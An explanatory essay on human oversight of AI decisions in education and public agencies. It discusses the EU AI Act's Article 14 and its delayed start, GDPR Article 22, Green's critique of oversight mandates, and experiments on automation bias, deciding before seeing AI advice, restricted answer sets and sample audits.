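In the most recent test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of words contained a given theme. Accuracy was about the same whether people saw an AI recommendation, saw only evidence from the AI, or had no AI. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, while those who saw only evidence needed about as much as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias, but it may have corrected some excess caution, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Whether the lower standard is harmful depends on whether it is worse to miss a theme or to report one that isn't there.

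All three experiments recruited members of the public online, who had no class to teach and no pupils they knew. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (2026) describes a quiz tool for the kind of decision the fractions teacher faces, but its developers haven't yet compared its reports in a study of teachers' decisions. They propose to give teachers realistic scenarios and score how defensible the teachers' choices are. That would be a better test than house prices, particularly if some teachers also received a plain recommendation.

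The extra effort that evaluative AI requires is a drawback for a teacher with a dozen decisions to make before the end of the day, but it may be an advantage for a student. If she has to weigh the evidence about two historical sources and choose which to trust, she is doing the work the exercise was meant to make her do.

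## Human oversight in law and in tests

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will soon require a college that lets a program place its students to have someone who can overrule the program. Lawmakers expect this person to prevent harm, but many of the judges, tutors and forecasters who could override a fairly good machine made its results worse.

### What European law requires

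The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that decide on admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education a person should get, or watch for cheating in tests. The list therefore covers a program that marks essays, and probably one that chooses between remedial and regular mathematics for a student.

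Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, go through the article's list of what overseers must be able to do, as far as the circumstances call for it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need.

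Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the clause on awareness as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. The attempt is modest because an adviser can know all about automation bias and still not know which of today's forty placements is wrong. The clause will also be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises the bias.

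These duties don't apply yet. For education they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 will now apply to AI systems used in education from 2 December 2027, according to the institute's *Article 14* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

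The preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The law also softens a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when a person consents, but they can still ask for a human to intervene.

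A college might try to avoid Article 22 by having an adviser sign every placement without reading it. Data protection authorities have said that this token gesture doesn't count, and in some guidance they treat a person who agrees with the machine too often as no real check. But frequent agreement is poor evidence of weak oversight when the machine is good. If a program is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect adviser would agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and one who overrode it more often to look independent would add mistakes.

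### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could do what the policies required.

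Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms well. They struggle to judge how accurate a prediction is, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London thought a face recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in some places they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the machine's reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

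He also sees a contradiction in asking staff to catch the mistakes of a program that their agency usually bought because it predicts better than they do. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, and the checker has to be more discerning when the machine is better, as the arithmetic of checking showed.

His second objection is that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about a risk score called COMPAS but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough to do so.

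Oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined officers. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green's evidence casts more doubt on the general assumption that human oversight works than on every use of it. He acknowledges that the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores. But his objection about legitimacy doesn't depend on people being bad overseers. Even if counsellors in Wisconsin had corrected every mistaken dropout score, the state might still have been wrong to use race to calculate the scores.

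### Checking the institution first

Green proposes that the agency should have to justify using the algorithm before anyone relies on it. He would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
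|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would have to show that the oversight works. It would test the arrangement first with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring the results after adopting it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that requires the city council to discuss surveillance technology in public and approve it.

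For a college, this would separate two decisions that oversight rules tend to treat alike. A well-tested program might place students in mathematics largely on its own, since the decision depends mostly on a forecast once staff have set the cut-off. Expelling a student requires far more discretion, so a person should decide, and the college would need evidence before showing that person a risk score.

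The proposal requires more evidence for the new method than for the old one. A college would have to prove that its program and advisers work well together, but not that its advisers place students well without the program. If the advisers are poor, more students are placed badly during each year of testing. Green says that keeping people in charge needn't mean leaving things as they are, but a fairer rule would require colleges to measure the advisers' results too. Public approval also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since voters may approve a bad system or reject a useful one.

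### What defenders reply

Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to cases where people caught a machine's errors and to designs that may help them do so.

Many defenders of human oversight hope that people will handle unusual cases better than machines. This hope is reasonable if the person knows something the machine doesn't, as the Allegheny County screeners did. It is less reasonable if she sees only the information the machine has already used, because that information doesn't always show that a case is unusual.

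Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible only if she can affect the outcome, knows enough about the situation and is in control of her own actions. By that standard, a college can't make an adviser responsible for a bad placement just by putting her name on it. This answers part of Green's worry about scapegoats, though an institution could still blame her.

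The argument from rights doesn't depend on accuracy, since a student may deserve a hearing even if hearings don't improve placements on average. Green accepts that people should make decisions that depend on ethics and context. He objects that a right to ask for human review helps only those who know about it and can face the process, and that the review often comes after the harm. These are good reasons to tell students about the right and to act quickly on requests. A student who asks for a review may also bring new information, which would make her case more worth checking than one picked at random.

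### A person in the loop

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts, and whether the adjustments help. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to forecast how 20 American high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. For each group of five students, participants chose forecasts from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and kept the two forecasts for each student within two percentiles of each other.

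One group had to submit the model's forecasts unchanged if they used them, and chose the model 66 per cent of the time. The other group could change the forecasts as much as they liked, and chose the model about 73 per cent of the time. But the second group's final forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

The people who could change the forecasts did so in 63 per cent of cases, so they weren't simply approving them, but they didn't single out the worst ones. They changed 60 per cent of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the more accurate ones. Their changes to the worst forecasts were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

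The participants probably could not have done much better, because they had the same nine facts about each student as the model and nobody told them how earlier forecasts had turned out. From those facts, they could not tell a student who would do far better than her profile suggested from one who would do as expected. The experiment is good evidence that a person with no extra information is poor at catching a model's large errors, but it is weaker evidence about a teacher who knows the student.

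The loss of accuracy was small, but greater use of the model did not offset it, because the human forecasts were just as good as the model's. By the earlier rule for when to allow changes, letting people adjust the forecasts would have been worthwhile only if the alternative to the model had been about six percentiles worse. Even so, when the researchers asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, from 0 for never to 100 for always, the average answer was 75.

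Other experiments on decisions have mostly had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The combination also did worse than the better of the two on decisions, but did relatively better on tasks such as writing.

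The comparison is demanding, since a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people alone. The experiments are also old by the standards of AI, and few of them used systems resembling today's language models. But if AI keeps improving, adding a person should lower accuracy on more tasks. The later experiment with tutors judging praise fits this pattern.

### What an effective overseer needs

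Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. She needs self-control, which she may lack if she is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to stay alert. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm.

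The adviser with forty files to clear before lunch can override any placement, but she has no time to find out which ones need it. If each override required paperwork, she would also have less motive to correct doubtful placements. Article 14 covers causal power and knowledge in some detail, but includes almost nothing about time, boredom or motives.

The conditions help identify why a particular check fails, but they don't show that anyone can meet them. If the machine is better than the overseer, knowledge is the hardest condition to meet, and it comes close to requiring the ability that Green doubts people have. Even with an answer key, the Greek teachers didn't fully correct a harsh AI mark. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how effective an overseer has to be in a given job, which a court or a college would most need to know.

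### Training people on errors

One remedy is to plant errors during training so that people learn what the machine's mistakes look like. Sterz and colleagues cite research on industrial process control as evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. Green cites reviews which found that training reduces automation bias in some respects but doesn't remove it.

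This remedy should work best if the machine's errors follow a pattern. Suppose the placement program misreads foreign transcripts. An adviser who sees ten examples can learn to check every foreign transcript, and will have little reason to distrust the other files. If the errors look like correct placements, the same training may only make her more suspicious of every file. None of this evidence comes from schools.

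### Showing uncertainty and limiting the choice

A program can also show a confidence score with each output. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits as inconsistent, and seeing uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate. The scores seem more useful for deciding who should handle a case, as in the experiment with photographs.

Another method limits the person's choice to a set of answers picked by the program. The set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If it has only one answer, the decision is automatic. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this method made the joint decisions of person and program more accurate on certain tasks.

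Suppose an AI marks essays out of ten and offers a teacher "6 or 7" for one of them. If its sets include the right mark for 95 per cent of essays, and she picks correctly from those sets 90 per cent of the time, then

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

so about 86 per cent of essays get the right mark. That is an improvement if she would have managed 75 per cent alone. But for the other 5 per cent of essays, she can't give the right mark however clearly she sees it. The method also does little for a choice between two courses, because a set with both of them in it doesn't narrow anything down.

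Restricting teachers to a set of marks may also conflict with the law. An overseer who can't go outside the set can't override the system as Article 14 describes, and when the set contains only one mark, the teacher has no decision to make. A school could let teachers leave the set if they give a reason, but it would then lose some of the benefit of restricting them.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

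People may judge more independently if they commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half of them judged each case before seeing an assessment supposedly from an AI, and the others saw it first. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the witnesses.

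In that case, 66 per cent of the people who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. But the people who judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it. After that, only 43 per cent of them were right, which was not clearly better than the 34 per cent in the other group. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright, and far more settled on "medium", which was also wrong.

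In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again made people's own answers more accurate when the AI was wrong, and the advantage again disappeared once they saw its assessment. In their final answers, 31 per cent of the people who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

Agudo and colleagues also describe more favourable results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and people were most accurate when they made their own forecast before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it. Buçinca and colleagues studied choices about healthier meals and found that people who decided first were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Deciding first therefore sometimes helps, but a person who forms a good judgement won't necessarily keep it.

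Agudo and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else settle any disagreement. This would preserve the person's first answer and show whether it differed from the machine's. But she would have to do the whole job herself before getting any help from the machine. A college might accept that for expulsions, but probably not for a thousand course placements.

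### Auditing a sample

Checking everything can also be a bad use of an expert's time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The researchers gathered a small number of people's opinions of the work and did not measure how many errors they caught, and the time limit made a full check nearly impossible.

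The alternative is to check a random sample with as much time as each case needs. Suppose a program normally misplaces 5 per cent of students. Each term, the college has advisers examine 100 randomly chosen placements, and it investigates the program if they find ten or more errors. This check will trigger an investigation about 94 per cent of the time if the error rate rises to 15 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of the time if the rate hasn't changed.

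These figures assume that the advisers can recognise a wrong placement when they have time to look, but for many students they can't do so until the results arrive. A sample of this size will also usually miss rare mistakes. If one placement in 1,000 is disastrous, there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a sample of 100 will contain one. The college would do better to search for disastrous placements separately, for example by reviewing every student whose placement changed sharply after a small correction to her file.

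None of these studies compares sampling with checking every case, so the argument for sampling rests on arithmetic and on how poorly hurried checks have worked. Sampling also doesn't help a misplaced student who isn't in the sample. She needs a way to ask for a review, and Article 22 may entitle her to one if no adviser looked at her placement.
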